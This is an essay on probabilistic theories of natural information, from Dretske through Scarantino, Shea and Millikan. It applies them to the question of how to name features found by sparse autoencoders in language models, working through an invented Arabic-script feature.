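# Probabilistic accounts of natural information and the content of features in trained models

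## What is natural information, and why give up perfect correlation?

Natural information is the information one state of the world carries about another because of a natural connection between them, rather than a convention. Smoke carries natural information about fire, and tree rings carry it about the age of the tree. Philosophers have worked on the notion since the 1970s, many of them hoping to explain knowledge and thought in terms of something that existed before there were any thinkers. The notion now has a second use in the study of trained neural networks. Researchers pick out recurring patterns in a network's internal states and give them names such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Each name is a claim about the pattern's content, meaning what the pattern indicates. Can any account of natural information justify choosing one such name over its rivals?

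Discussions of natural information usually start from a contrast that the philosopher H. P. Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957) between two uses of the word "mean". In his first example, a patient's spots mean measles. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. In his second, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. A speaker can say this and then add that the bus isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. The person who rang the bell also meant something by it, while nobody meant anything by the spots. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. What a sign naturally means must be true, and much of the later argument is over whether natural information should have to be true as well.

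### Dretske's definition and its price

Fred Dretske gave the idea a probabilistic form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. According to his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone. Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. Stegmann, in *Evolution and information*, illustrates the role of k with Dretske's shell game, in which a nut lies under one of four shells. Players who have already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty learn from an empty shell 3 that the nut is under shell 4. A newcomer who sees only the empty shell 3 learns just that the nut is not there.

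Dretske held that a signal carries the information that F only if it gives F a probability of 1, and he had three reasons for rejecting a lower threshold such as 0.9. First, a signal could then make F and G each 0.91 probable but make the two together only about 0.83 probable (if they are independent given the signal). It would carry the information that F and the information that G, but not the information that F and G, which Dretske found unacceptable. Second, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. Dretske called this the xerox principle. With a threshold of 0.9, the principle can fail, because two links of 0.91 can multiply to about 0.83 even though each link meets the threshold. His third reason concerned knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls very probably holds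 a red one, but doesn't know that it is red. Dretske saw no reason to say that such a person has the information that it is red.

Hardly any everyday signal correlates perfectly with what it signals. Smoke can come from a smoke machine, and an animal can give its alarm call at a harmless shadow. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), calls this the Stringency Problem and illustrates it with a doorbell. Dretske could partly answer the problem because he treated some background facts, such as intact wires and the absence of a button-pressing demon, as fixed "channel conditions", so the possibility that they fail does not lower the probability of a visitor. Scarantino is willing to accept these two conditions. But children who ring the bell and run away are an ordinary nuisance, and they also bring the probability below 1. Treating their absence as fixed, and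 doing the same for every other source of false alarms, would make the correlation perfect only by stipulation.

Patrick Suppes had made the complaint much earlier, in *Probability and information* (1983). He considered a Geiger counter whose click supposedly guarantees an alpha ray, and objected that physicists expect some false alarms and some misses in real counting experiments. Only the false alarms count against Dretske, because a counter that missed half the particles would still meet his definition if it never clicked without one. Suppes also went through the arguments for requiring a probability of 1. He thought it was an ordinary fact about probability that two claims can each be probable and their conjunction less so. He also thought people expect real-world copies to lose information along a chain. And he denied that information has to amount to knowledge, since a lawyer's office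 may have information about the lawyer's whereabouts without knowing where he is.

These replies seem good enough to justify looking for a weaker notion, though they do not show that Dretske's is useless. An account that drops the requirement that the probability be 1 also loses the guarantee of truth that came with it, or has to find that guarantee elsewhere. The strict conception is also still in use. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) defines natural information as lawful covariation and uses tree rings as the example. The example is awkward because, as Stegmann points out, a cold spell can make a tree grow an extra ring, and people still date wood well enough.

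Several of Dretske's successors accept imperfect correlation but disagree about what else a signal needs to carry information. Ruth Millikan proposed a theory of local natural information, Nicholas Shea a theory of correlational information, Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini a probability-raising theory, and Brian Skyrms a theory of content vectors.

### Coincidence and probability raising

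In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* (2015), Stegmann distinguishes two meanings of "correlation" in this literature. The first is the degree of coincidence between a signal A and a condition B, which is the proportion of As that come with a B, written P(B | A). The second is probability raising, which means that B is more probable given A than without A.

Stegmann's example keeps the degree of coincidence fixed and varies how much difference A makes to the probability of B. In the first case, 20% of As come with a B, and B never occurs without A. P(B | A) is then 0.2 and P(B | not-A) is 0, so A raises the probability of B by 20 percentage points. In the second case, B also occurs on 20% of the occasions when A is absent. The degree of coincidence is still 20%, but A now makes no difference to the probability of B. Detecting this change requires counting how often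 B occurs without A.

We can also compare P(B | A) with P(B), the overall probability of B. P(B) is a weighted average of P(B | A) and P(B | not-A), so it lies between them if A sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't. A therefore makes B more probable than it is without A exactly when A makes B more probable than it is overall.

Animals are sensitive to the difference. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) trained eighty rats to press a bar for food. He then removed the bars and, in each of five daily sessions, played twelve two-minute tones, which served as the conditioned stimulus (CS). Ten groups of rats received electric shocks with different probabilities during the tone and outside it. Afterwards, Rescorla returned the bars, stopped the shocks, and measured how much the tone reduced the rats' pressing, a sign of fear.

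Rats learned to fear a tone when the probability of shock was 0.4 in each two minutes of tone and 0 otherwise, and also when the probabilities were 0.2 and 0. They hardly reacted to the tone when the probability was the same with and without it, whether 0.2 or 0.4. The strongest evidence here against the idea that mere pairing is enough comes from comparing the group with probabilities of 0.1 and 0 to the group with 0.4 and 0.4. At those probabilities, the first group had about 6 shocks during tones over the whole of its training and the second had about 24, yet the first group showed considerably more fear.

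Rescorla considered another explanation, that shocks delivered without the tone draw a rat's attention to other things, so that it ignores the tone in the test. He thought this could plausibly explain the data at hand, but not earlier findings in which a tone that signalled safety actively reduced fear. Probability raising is also not enough for learning. A rat that already expects a shock from a noise will not learn to expect it from a light that comes on together with the noise, even though the light also raises the probability of shock. Psychologists call this blocking, and Stegmann uses it to warn that what a relation between events allows an animal to learn is a separate question from what scientists mean by "information". Rescorla's experiments address the question about learning, so they give a good reason to care about probability raising but don't settle whether it defines information.

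### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Most units, or "neurons", respond to more than one kind of thing. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a single neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

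Researchers therefore look at combinations of neurons. A list of 512 activations, for example, is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a feature direction is a direction in that space, also written as a list of 512 numbers. To find how far a token's activations lie along the direction, researchers scale the direction to length 1, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add the products. The feature is active on the token when this sum, called the projection, is large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions of this sort. They also hypothesize that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, because the directions only need to be almost at right angles to one another.

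Nobody knows in advance which directions to look at. A common way to find candidates is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler model that engineers train to rewrite the activations of the first. Its encoder takes the activations x for a token and computes a number fᵢ(x), zero or greater, for each entry in a large dictionary. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions dᵢ, plus a constant b:

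x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total size of the weights fᵢ(x). The second penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, hence the "sparse" in the name. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported an early case in which a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. The largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token.

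"Active" here means that fᵢ(x) is above zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains that some other designs set every value below a learned threshold to zero, and others keep only the k largest values for each token. So the number of tokens on which a feature is active depends partly on an engineering choice, as does any probability computed from that number.

To train a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, for instance whether a token is in Arabic script, then collects tokens labeled with the right answer and trains a small model to predict that answer from the network's activations. An autoencoder is trained without these labels, so someone has to look through the text on which a feature is active afterward and decide what to call it.

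### Two tests and a running example

A theory of content could help with that decision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the question of whether the content of such a vector depends on its relation to the network's inputs or to its outputs. It also notes that loose talk of "features" hides how many different kinds of content a network might represent. A theory that is useful here should pass two tests.

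The first is that it gives determinate content, meaning that once its inputs are fixed, it selects one content from the rival candidates. The inputs are whatever the account needs before it can be applied, such as a population of cases or background data. Dretske did not intend his theory to do this. He remarked that a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle.

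The second test is for non-trivial content. An account passes if it rules out most candidate contents for a signal and assigns contents less freely to an untrained network, whose internal settings are still random. *Representation in large language models* (2025) shows why this test is needed. In that paper, an internal state meets the information condition for representing something if the mutual information between the two is above zero. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Very little in a large body of text is perfectly independent of everything else, so this condition by itself allows a great many contents. The paper therefore adds further conditions on how the system uses the information.

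An account can pass either test and fail the other. A rule that always picked the candidate first in alphabetical order would give determinate content, but it would do so for a random network as readily as for a trained one. Another account might rule out all but two candidates and provide no way to choose between them.

We can compare the accounts using one invented case. Its counts are fictional, but features like it exist. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found one for Arabic script in a small model. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues found features strongly tied to particular languages. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, and there are three candidates for what its activity indicates.

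| Candidate condition | Tokens | Feature active | Feature inactive | Share of all tokens | Share of active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Arabic script | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 | 0.8% | 76% |
| B: non-Latin script | 50,000 | 9,800 | 40,200 | 5% | 98% |
| C: Arabic-script sports report | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.05% | 5% |
| All tokens | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the degree of coincidence, P(condition | active). The shares do not add up to 100% because the candidates are nested, with C inside A and A inside B. Of the 10,000 active tokens, 500 come from Arabic-script sports reports, 7,100 from other Arabic-script text, 2,200 from other non-Latin scripts and 200 from outside all three candidates. Each name has some support. B covers nearly all the active tokens, and the feature is active on every token of C. It is inactive on 400 of A's tokens, but someone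 reading a sample of the active text would probably choose A as the name.

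## Is raising a probability enough to carry information?

In the running example, 2,400 of the 10,000 tokens that activate the feature are not in Arabic script. According to the *veridicality thesis*, a signal carries natural information about something only if that thing is the case, so smoke from a smoke machine carries no information about fire. The thesis likewise implies that the feature's activity on those 2,400 tokens carries no information about Arabic script.

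Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, reject the veridicality thesis and put a thesis about probability raising in its place. If a signal's being F carries natural information about an object's being G, they hold, then

P(G | F) > P(G | not-F)

As stated, this is only a necessary condition, but Stegmann points out that they clearly mean it to be sufficient as well. On their view, a patient's spots carry information about measles, even if that patient has mumps instead, because patients with spots are more likely to have measles than patients without.

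The same reasoning applies to the call that vervet monkeys give when an eagle approaches. Suppose an eagle is near on 90 of every 100 occasions when a monkey gives the call, and on 1 of every 100 occasions when no monkey does. The call then raises the probability of an eagle from 0.01 to 0.9. On the ten occasions when a monkey calls and there is no eagle, the mistaken call still carries information about an eagle, because both probabilities describe calls of this type in general.

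Scarantino and Piccinini distinguish information *that* o is G from information *about* o being G, and they agree that a signal can carry the first only if o is G. In the doorbell example, a prankster's ring does not carry the information that a visitor is at the door. It does carry information about there being a visitor, which they also describe as the information that a visitor is *probably* at the door. Dretske had drawn the same distinction, writing that information about something comes in degrees, whereas the information that it is F is all or nothing. The two sides differ over whether the weaker kind deserves much attention. Dretske wanted information to explain knowledge, which requires truth, while Scarantino and Piccinini want it to explain behavior. An animal that runs from the sound of a predator, for example, relies on a correlation that sometimes fails.

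### Background data and two kinds of support

Scarantino developed the idea further in 2015, with a theory in which information is a relation between a signal, a state of affairs, and a set of background data. The background data are propositions, and nobody has to know them.

Whether an observation raises or lowers a probability can depend on the background data, as an example Scarantino borrows from the statistician I. J. Good shows. Suppose the background data are that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow, and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black crow. This was about ten times as likely in the world with the white crow. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all crows are black drops from 0.5 to about 0.09. Relative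 to other background data, the same black crow would make it more probable that all crows are black.

A signal F carries *incremental information* about G, relative to background data d, when it changes the probability of G:

P(G | F, d) ≠ P(G | d)

The information is positive if the probability goes up and negative if it goes down. Scarantino distinguishes this from the *overall support* for G, which is G's resulting probability, P(G | F, d). The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already noticed in 1950 that saying evidence "confirms" a hypothesis can mean either that it makes the hypothesis highly probable or that it makes it more probable than before. Dretske's definition required both a high probability and an increase.

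Scarantino includes both quantities in his definition of a signal's content. For every state the source could be in, the content specifies how much the signal has supported or countersupported that state, and how probable the state now is. He measures the change by the log-ratio, log2 of P(G | F, d) divided by P(G | d). In an example from Dretske, a signal changes the probabilities of a source's four possible states from 0.25 each to 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. Dretske thought the best we could do was to say that the source is probably in the second state. On Scarantino's definition, the content includes the second state's new probability of 0.8, its increase of about 1.7 bits, and the corresponding figures for the other three states, which have each lost between 1.8 and 2.1 bits.

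Each list is inadequate without the other. A list of final probabilities alone would give content to a signal unrelated to the source, since every state still has some probability after such a signal. A list of changes alone, which is all that Skyrms's account uses, omits how likely each state now is, which is usually what a receiver most wants to know. Peter Godfrey-Smith had suggested in a review of Skyrms that there is probably no need to choose between the two, and Scarantino agrees.

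### Accidental correlations and objective information

Unlike Millikan and Shea, Scarantino does not require a correlation to hold for a reason. His example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose your background data include the fact that all the coins in Goodman's pocket happen to be silver. If you then learn that a certain coin is in his pocket, you have learned that it is silver. The correlation is accidental. Dropping a copper coin into the pocket would break it, and it gives no guidance about tomorrow's coins. Scarantino accepts both limitations, but he thinks they show only that accidental correlations don't transmit information *reliably*.

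He admits that his earlier work with Piccinini was unclear about this. They mentioned only probability raising in their official definition, but in informal summaries they described "reliable" correlations that would persist in other circumstances. Stegmann shows that these are different requirements. Footprints of a certain shape may raise the probability of quail by 94 percentage points in one forest but by only 54 in another, where pheasants leave similar prints. A predator that moved between the forests could not rely on the strong correlation found in the first.

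Scarantino argues that the information a signal carries depends on background data, because what someone can learn from a signal depends on what data they already have. He therefore gives up Dretske's hope for information that exists "out there" whether or not anyone could use it, but he keeps a more modest kind of objectivity. The signal and the background data together determine what information the signal carries, and nobody's opinion can change it. Similarly, a car's speed is 60 miles per hour only relative to some observer, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

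This works only if the probabilities are objective too. Many Bayesians allow two rational people with the same evidence to assign different probabilities, and on their view information would vary from person to person. Scarantino therefore has to reject their view and hold that there is one correct probability for a hypothesis given the evidence. He is willing to treat probabilities either as measures of how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis or as the degrees of belief that the evidence makes rational. Neither interpretation requires repeated trials, which helps him with an example of Millikan's in which Suzy's mitten, lying on the walk to the side door, is a sign that she is home from school. Even if this only ever happens once, the mitten makes it rational to be more confident that she is home.

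### Signals that occur without what they signal

Shea's 2007 definition is worded differently from Scarantino and Piccinini's. Shea writes that when a signal raises the probability of a condition for a reason, it carries the information *that* the condition obtains. He also accepts that signals that occur without the condition are "instances of the type which carries correlational information". Stegmann takes this to imply that a mistaken alarm call carries the false information that an eagle is there. He reports that the philosopher D. M. Kraemer considers this a major problem for Shea, since almost everyone in the debate assumes that natural information cannot be false. Stegmann adds that philosophers usually distinguish representations from natural information by saying that only representations can be wrong, so Shea would need another way to tell them apart.

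Millikan avoids false information by holding that only calls connected with eagles in the usual way carry information about eagles, so the mistaken call carries none. Stegmann objects that if a call carries information because it belongs to a type that correlates with eagles, then the mistaken call should carry it too, because it belongs to the same type. Millikan must therefore be relying on something more than correlation. Stegmann also notes that if the two calls sound the same, monkeys will respond to both in the same way.

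Scarantino attacks Millikan's view with an invented medical case. A patient has a 0.1 probability of having each of dengue, measles, and flu. Given a fever, the probabilities become 0.0001 for dengue, 0.99 for measles, and 0.1001 for flu. (These add up to more than 1, so some patients must have two of the diseases.) If the patient turns out to have dengue, then on Scarantino's reading of Millikan the fever was a natural sign of dengue, even though it made dengue a thousand times less likely. Millikan could fix this by requiring a sign to raise the probability of what it signifies. But if the patient has only flu, the fever would still be a sign of flu, whose probability it barely raised, and not of measles, which anyone who knew the figures would have diagnosed.

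Scarantino makes a similar argument about a rat that has learned to expect a shock when a bell rings. Once in a thousand trials, sugar pellets follow the bell instead. On Millikan's view, the bell is a sign of sugar on that occasion, yet the rat freezes as usual. I think this argument is weaker than the one about the fever case.

The rat freezes because bells raised the probability of shocks during its training. Stegmann argues that such an explanation needs only a general correlation between bells and shocks. It works whether or not this particular bell carried information about a shock, so Millikan can accept it. The fever case is harder for her because she calls the notion of a natural sign "at root an epistemic notion", and nobody could have learned from the fever that the patient had flu.

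Stegmann finds a more attractive answer in Scarantino and Piccinini's use of "probably". When a prankster rings a doorbell, the ring carries the information that a visitor is there with some increased probability, and that information is true even though the doorstep is empty. A mistaken signal can therefore carry information without carrying false information.

"Probably", however, can mean either that a visitor is more likely than before or that a visitor is likely. Both are true when an ordinary doorbell rings. In an example from Scarantino, G has a probability of 0.02 given the signal and 0.01 without it, so the signal makes G more likely without making it likely. On Shea's definition, the signal carries the information that G, provided the correlation holds for a reason, even though G is absent 98 out of 100 times the signal occurs. Weakening the content to "probably G" does not help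 if that means G is likely, since this is false every time the signal occurs, even when G is present. It is still true that G is twice as probable with the signal as without it, and that its probability is now 0.02.

Scarantino acknowledges that Shea could write the low probability into the condition, so that the signal carries the information that G obtains with low probability. He prefers his own wording because he thinks it is less likely to mislead. If Shea did take this option, their accounts would differ mainly in that Shea's requires a reason.

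If the content of a feature's activity consists only of correct probabilities, the activity can't be mistaken. To say that a neural network has misrepresented an English word as Arabic, we need a theory of representation in addition to a theory of natural information. Scarantino intends his account only as a starting point for a theory of representation.

### The feature and its background data

To apply Scarantino's account to the running example, we can begin with background data that include only the make-up of the million tokens. These data give the following probabilities for a token picked at random.

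| Condition | Before | Given that the feature is active | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Arabic script | 0.8% | 76% | +6.57 |
| B: non-Latin script | 5% | 98% | +4.29 |
| C: Arabic-script sports report | 0.05% | 5% | +6.64 |
| None of these | 95% | 2% | −5.57 |

Scarantino defines content for mutually exclusive states. A, B and C overlap, but we can still calculate both quantities for each. The feature's activity carries positive incremental information about all three and negative information about everything else. When a token is active, A and B are likely but C is not, because 95% of active tokens come from outside C. So raised probability alone doesn't rule out C, but a requirement that the condition be likely would.

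That still leaves A and B. B has the most overall support and C has the largest increase. A human reader would probably choose A, which is at the top of neither list. Scarantino's definition of content includes both lists in full, so it doesn't select a single candidate and fails the test of determinate content, although he did not design it to pass.

We also cannot choose a name by counting the feature's mistakes. The feature is active by mistake on 2,400 tokens if it indicates A, 200 if it indicates B, and 9,500 if it indicates C. Choosing the name that gives the fewest mistakes would favor the broadest candidate, and a candidate that covered every token would give none.

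The result depends on the background data. If they include the fact that the token is in a non-Latin script, B is already certain, so the feature's activity carries no information about it. The activity raises the probability of A from 16% to about 78%, and that of C from 1% to about 5%. It now makes only A both more likely than before and more likely than not. If the background data instead include the fact that the token is in Arabic script, A and B are both already certain, and the activity carries information only about C, whose probability rises from 6.25% to about 6.6%.

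For animals, Scarantino recommends using the background data available to the organisms that use the signal. Millikan, in *Natural Signs*, similarly treats natural information as an affordance, something that offers a possibility of use to the particular animal or species that would interpret it. The closest thing to a user inside a network is the later layers that receive the activations. But those layers receive numbers, whereas background data are propositions. To credit the layers with the proposition that the token is in a non-Latin script, we would have to say that some other activation carries that information, and then find the background data for that activation too.

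Dretske's k, the receiver's prior knowledge, raised a similar problem. He replied that we can apply the definition repeatedly until we reach information that depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out the details.

We could use the network's other activations as the background data instead of propositions. A sparse autoencoder calculates the feature's value from the activations for that token, so if the background data include all of those activations, they already determine whether the feature is active. Learning that it is active then changes no probabilities, and the feature carries no incremental information about anything. If the background data include none of the activations, we are back to the table above. If they include only some, we have to decide which, and Scarantino's theory offers no rule for deciding.

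Scarantino's definition also lets us use the researcher's background data. The table then describes what the feature's activity supports for someone who knows the make-up of the corpus and nothing else about the token. This is an objective fact in Scarantino's sense, but it concerns what a researcher could learn from the feature. The later layers of the network may have access to much more data, or much less.

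## Must the correlation hold for a reason?

On Scarantino's account, accidental correlations can carry information, so the feature in the running example carries information even about conditions that correlate with its activity only by chance. Shea requires the correlation to hold for a reason. If he is right, some candidates for the feature's content are ruled out, however much the feature's activity raises their probability.

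Shea introduced the requirement in *Consumers need information* (2007). Biologists often explain an animal's success by saying that a true representation caused its behavior. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Shea thought a theory of content should justify such explanations if it can. He argued that teleosemantics, which bases a representation's content on its biological function, cannot do so for simple organisms, so he added a condition about what a signal correlates with.

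Both Stegmann and Scarantino quote the resulting definition. A type of signal R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some spatio-temporal domain,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

This is probability raising with some restrictions on what R is, what kind of probability counts, and why the inequality holds.

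### Types, chances and reasons

R is a type of signal, such as the eagle call, rather than one particular call. Philosophers refer to each particular call as a "token" of the type, and Shea writes "is tokened" where the formula above has "occurs". Because the word pieces that a language model processes are also called tokens, "occurrence" is a safer term. In the running example, R is the feature being active, and R occurs each time the feature is active on a word piece.

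Shea also wants R identified without reference to its meaning. Otherwise we would have to know what a signal means before we could count how often it occurs. The feature meets this condition, because we can check whether fᵢ(x) is above zero without interpreting the feature. On this account, a single occurrence carries information because of its type. Stegmann points out that Shea describes an incoming bee's dance as carrying information about nectar, although the correlation holds for dances in general.

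The probabilities are chances, which Shea regards as objective and "not merely a matter of frequencies". A fair coin that lands heads seven times in ten still has a 0.5 chance of heads. Shea left the exact interpretation open, but Scarantino notes that Shea's example, the chance that a lump of uranium-238 will emit an alpha particle within a year, suggests a propensity, meaning a physical tendency to produce an outcome.

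Propensities are hard to apply here because, as Stegmann objects, theories of natural information usually need the probability of a cause given its effect. A ball struck in a certain way may have a tendency to hit the net, but an alarm call has no tendency to produce the eagle that caused it. Likewise, the feature's activity does not put Arabic characters into the text, though they cause the activity. By 2018 Shea allowed several interpretations of probability, among them frequencies that rest on laws of nature. Such frequencies can give the probability of a cause given its effect.

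The herb *Campanulastrum americanum*, described in Shea (2014), *Two Modes of Transgenerational Information Transmission*, provides a good example of a common reason. It can germinate in autumn and flower the next summer, which suits a sunny gap between trees, or germinate in spring and flower in its second summer, which suits shade. A germinating seed presumably can't detect whether it is in sun or shade, but it seems to receive something from its mother that correlates with the light where she grew. Seeds do not travel far, so the seedling will probably have similar light.

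The mother's surroundings and the seed's short journey together explain the correlation in future seeds as well as past ones. The father's DNA is a much worse guide because the wind carries it from an area far larger than a typical patch of sun or shade.

A correlation can also acquire a reason that it lacked at first. In the same work, Shea considers a heritable variant that arises at random and so initially carries no information about the external environment. If the variant then spreads by natural selection because its effects suit that environment, its presence comes to correlate with the conditions that favored it, and selection is the reason for the correlation.

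The reason does not have to hold everywhere. In a review of one of Millikan's books, Shea wrote that the correlations organisms rely on usually hold only for a limited time and in a limited area, which leaves the problem of choosing the domain.

### The revised definition

In 2018 Shea divided the idea in two. An item a being in state F now carries *correlational information* about an item b being in state G whenever

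P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb)

This definition does not mention a reason, although Shea still assumes that the probabilities have a basis in laws of nature. He moves the explicit requirement to a narrower notion, *exploitable correlational information*. This requires regions D and D′ such that, when a is in D and b is in D′, F either raises the probability of G for a "univocal reason" or lowers it for one. "Univocal" means that the same reason applies throughout.

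The new definition compares the probability of G given the signal with its overall probability, rather than with its probability when the signal is absent. As we saw earlier, this makes no difference to whether the signal raises the probability of G. Unlike the 2007 definition, the new one also counts signals that lower it. A call that means the eagle has gone, for example, is useful because it makes an eagle less likely. The two regions allow for signals that occur away from the thing they concern, as when a bee dances in the hive about nectar in a field. F must change the probability of G in the same direction throughout those regions. If a signal made predators more likely in some places and less likely in others, an organism that couldn't tell these places apart could do little with it.

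To show why one reason must apply throughout, Shea imagines a particular shade of green, green-123, that is a sign of illness-causing bacteria on meat and happens to be a sign of a plant's protective toxin on leaves. Someone who gets ill from green-123 meat and then avoids green-123 leaves will be right, but only by accident, since nothing about the bacteria explains the toxin. Green-123 raises the probability of poison on both meat and leaves, and each correlation is exploitable on its own, but no single reason covers the combined region.

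Shea extends the definition to signals that vary by degree. A person who has compared the ages of a few trees with their ring counts can conclude that a tree with forty-two rings is probably forty-two years old, even if they have never seen forty-two rings before, because the same growth process connects every count with an age. A feature's activity also varies by degree, so we could ask whether its strength, and not just its presence, tracks something for a single reason.

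### Carrying information and justifying an inference

According to Stegmann, Shea argued for the requirement in 2007 on the grounds that accidental correlations explain nothing. Suppose a monkey escapes ten eagles by hiding whenever it hears a call. If eagles cause the calls, that explains why hiding at the right moment kept working. If the calls and eagles coincided ten times by chance, we could still describe each escape, but saying that the two were correlated would add nothing to those descriptions. In 2018 Shea put more weight on learning. An animal uses past cases to form expectations about new ones, and those expectations are well founded only if whatever produced the correlation in the past cases is also present in the new ones.

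Scarantino holds that the kind of information Shea defined in 2007 is, with a few caveats, a special case of positive incremental information. On this view, requiring a reason for the correlation confuses carrying information with carrying it reliably. The example of the silver coins in Goodman's pocket was meant to show this difference.

The coin example works because the background data already cover every coin in the pocket, so someone with those data doesn't need to extend a pattern from a sample to new cases. Shea is concerned with animals that must. The example therefore shows that an accidental correlation can carry information in Scarantino's sense, but not that animals could safely learn from one. Scarantino concedes that the requirement that a correlation hold for a reason may have to return in a theory of representation, because only reliably transmitted information is likely to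 give rise to representations.

Stegmann suggests that the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the word "can". Saying that an animal can infer one thing from another may mean that it is able to make the inference or that it is justified in making it. An accidental correlation is enough for the ability, because learning and evolution respond to useful correlations whether or not anything sustains them. In experiments he cites, rats learned to avoid a food even though X-rays, not the food, had made them ill. But if nothing sustains the correlation, the animal arguably isn't justified in relying on it next time.

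This seems right about what Shea and Scarantino each want from a theory, but a reason behind a correlation does little by itself to justify inferring one thing from the other. In another of Stegmann's examples, a signal raises the probability of a condition from 5% to 45%. An animal that infers the condition every time it receives the signal will be wrong 55% of the time, even if the correlation has an excellent explanation.

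Stegmann also considers a proposal by Dretske that we are entitled to beliefs we can't help having. A conditioned rat might be entitled to its expectation in this way, but so might a rat that acquired its expectation from a coincidence. The proposal therefore gives no reason to prefer correlations that hold for a reason. The requirement that a correlation hold for a reason matters when we ask whether an expectation will hold in new cases. Anyone who names a feature from a sample of text and then uses the name on other text expects the correlation to hold there too.

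### Three correlations in a training set

Suppose the million tokens in the running example come from the network's training data. We can compare Arabic script with two invented conditions. The first is that the token comes from a particular news site, which supplied 90% of the Arabic text in the data and no other text. The second is that the token's position in the file is a multiple of 1,000.

| Condition | Tokens | Feature active | Share of all tokens | Share of active tokens | Source of the correlation |
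|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 8,000 | 7,600 | 0.8% | 76% | The characters cause the activity |
| The news site | 7,200 | 6,840 | 0.72% | 68.4% | The engineers' choice of sources |
| Every thousandth token | 1,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% | Luck |

The feature's activity raises the probability of all three. It makes the news site 95 times as probable, the same ratio as for Arabic script, because the feature is active on 95% of Arabic tokens whether or not they come from the site. It also doubles the probability that the token's position is a multiple of 1,000.

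The lucky correlation would disappear in a second million tokens collected in the same way. Position has nothing to do with the feature, so we should expect the feature to be active on about 10 of the 1,000 tokens at those positions, not 20. The correlation with the news site would hold in this second sample but fail if the engineers collected Arabic text from many other sites. The correlation with Arabic script would hold in both cases, provided the network kept responding to the characters in the same way. Some correlations that also depend on facts about people would hold in both cases too. For example, Arabic text mentions Cairo more often than most text does because many people who write about Cairo write in Arabic.

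When there are many conditions to check, many will correlate with the feature by chance. If tokens were independent of one another, a condition that covered 1,000 tokens and had no connection with the feature would have about a 0.3% chance of including 20 or more active tokens. Among 10,000 such conditions, about 30 should do so. Around four in ten would include at least 11, which is enough for the feature's activity to raise the condition's probability slightly within the sample. Large coincidences should be even more common in real text, because neighboring words tend to concern the same subject.

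Shea cannot dismiss all of these on the ground that they are frequencies in a sample and not chances. If someone draws a token at random from the finished file and the feature is active on it, the chance that its position is a multiple of 1,000 really is 0.2%. The requirement for a reason therefore has to exclude the correlation. The reason has to be something that would also apply to tokens the engineers have not yet collected. If it could simply be that the file contains the tokens it does, every correlation in the file would have a reason and the requirement would exclude nothing.

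The news site is harder to classify. Shea's 2007 definition requires a *natural* reason, and one could argue that an engineer's choice of sources is not natural. But this reading would also exclude the tones in Rescorla's experiment, which raised the probability of a shock only because he arranged the shocks that way, and his rats still learned from them. It seems better to count human arrangements as reasons and say that the resulting correlations hold only as far as the arrangements extend. The feature's activity then carries correlational information about the news site in text collected like the original, but not in Arabic text from elsewhere.

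Stegmann's distinction between ability and justification also applies to the network. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training data. If words peculiar to the news site help to predict the next token, training can make the network rely on them, just as the rats came to avoid a harmless food. Training repeatedly on the same small set of text can also make the network rely on a lucky correlation. A correlation that a network has learned therefore may not hold in new text.

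### The three candidates again

The requirement excludes multiples of 1,000 altogether, and it excludes the news site once we consider text from other sources. It has less effect on A (Arabic script), B (non-Latin script) and C (Arabic-script sports reports). A meets the requirement because the network's response to Arabic characters explains the correlation.

The network's response to Arabic is enough by itself to keep B from having the same problem as green-123. Arabic accounts for 7,600 of the 9,800 active tokens in B, and other scripts account for the other 2,200. If the network's responses to these scripts have different causes, no single reason explains the whole correlation. But if the feature had been inactive on all 2,200 tokens in other scripts, 7,600 of the 7,800 active tokens would still have been non-Latin. The activity would then raise the probability of B from 5% to about 97%,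 for one reason.

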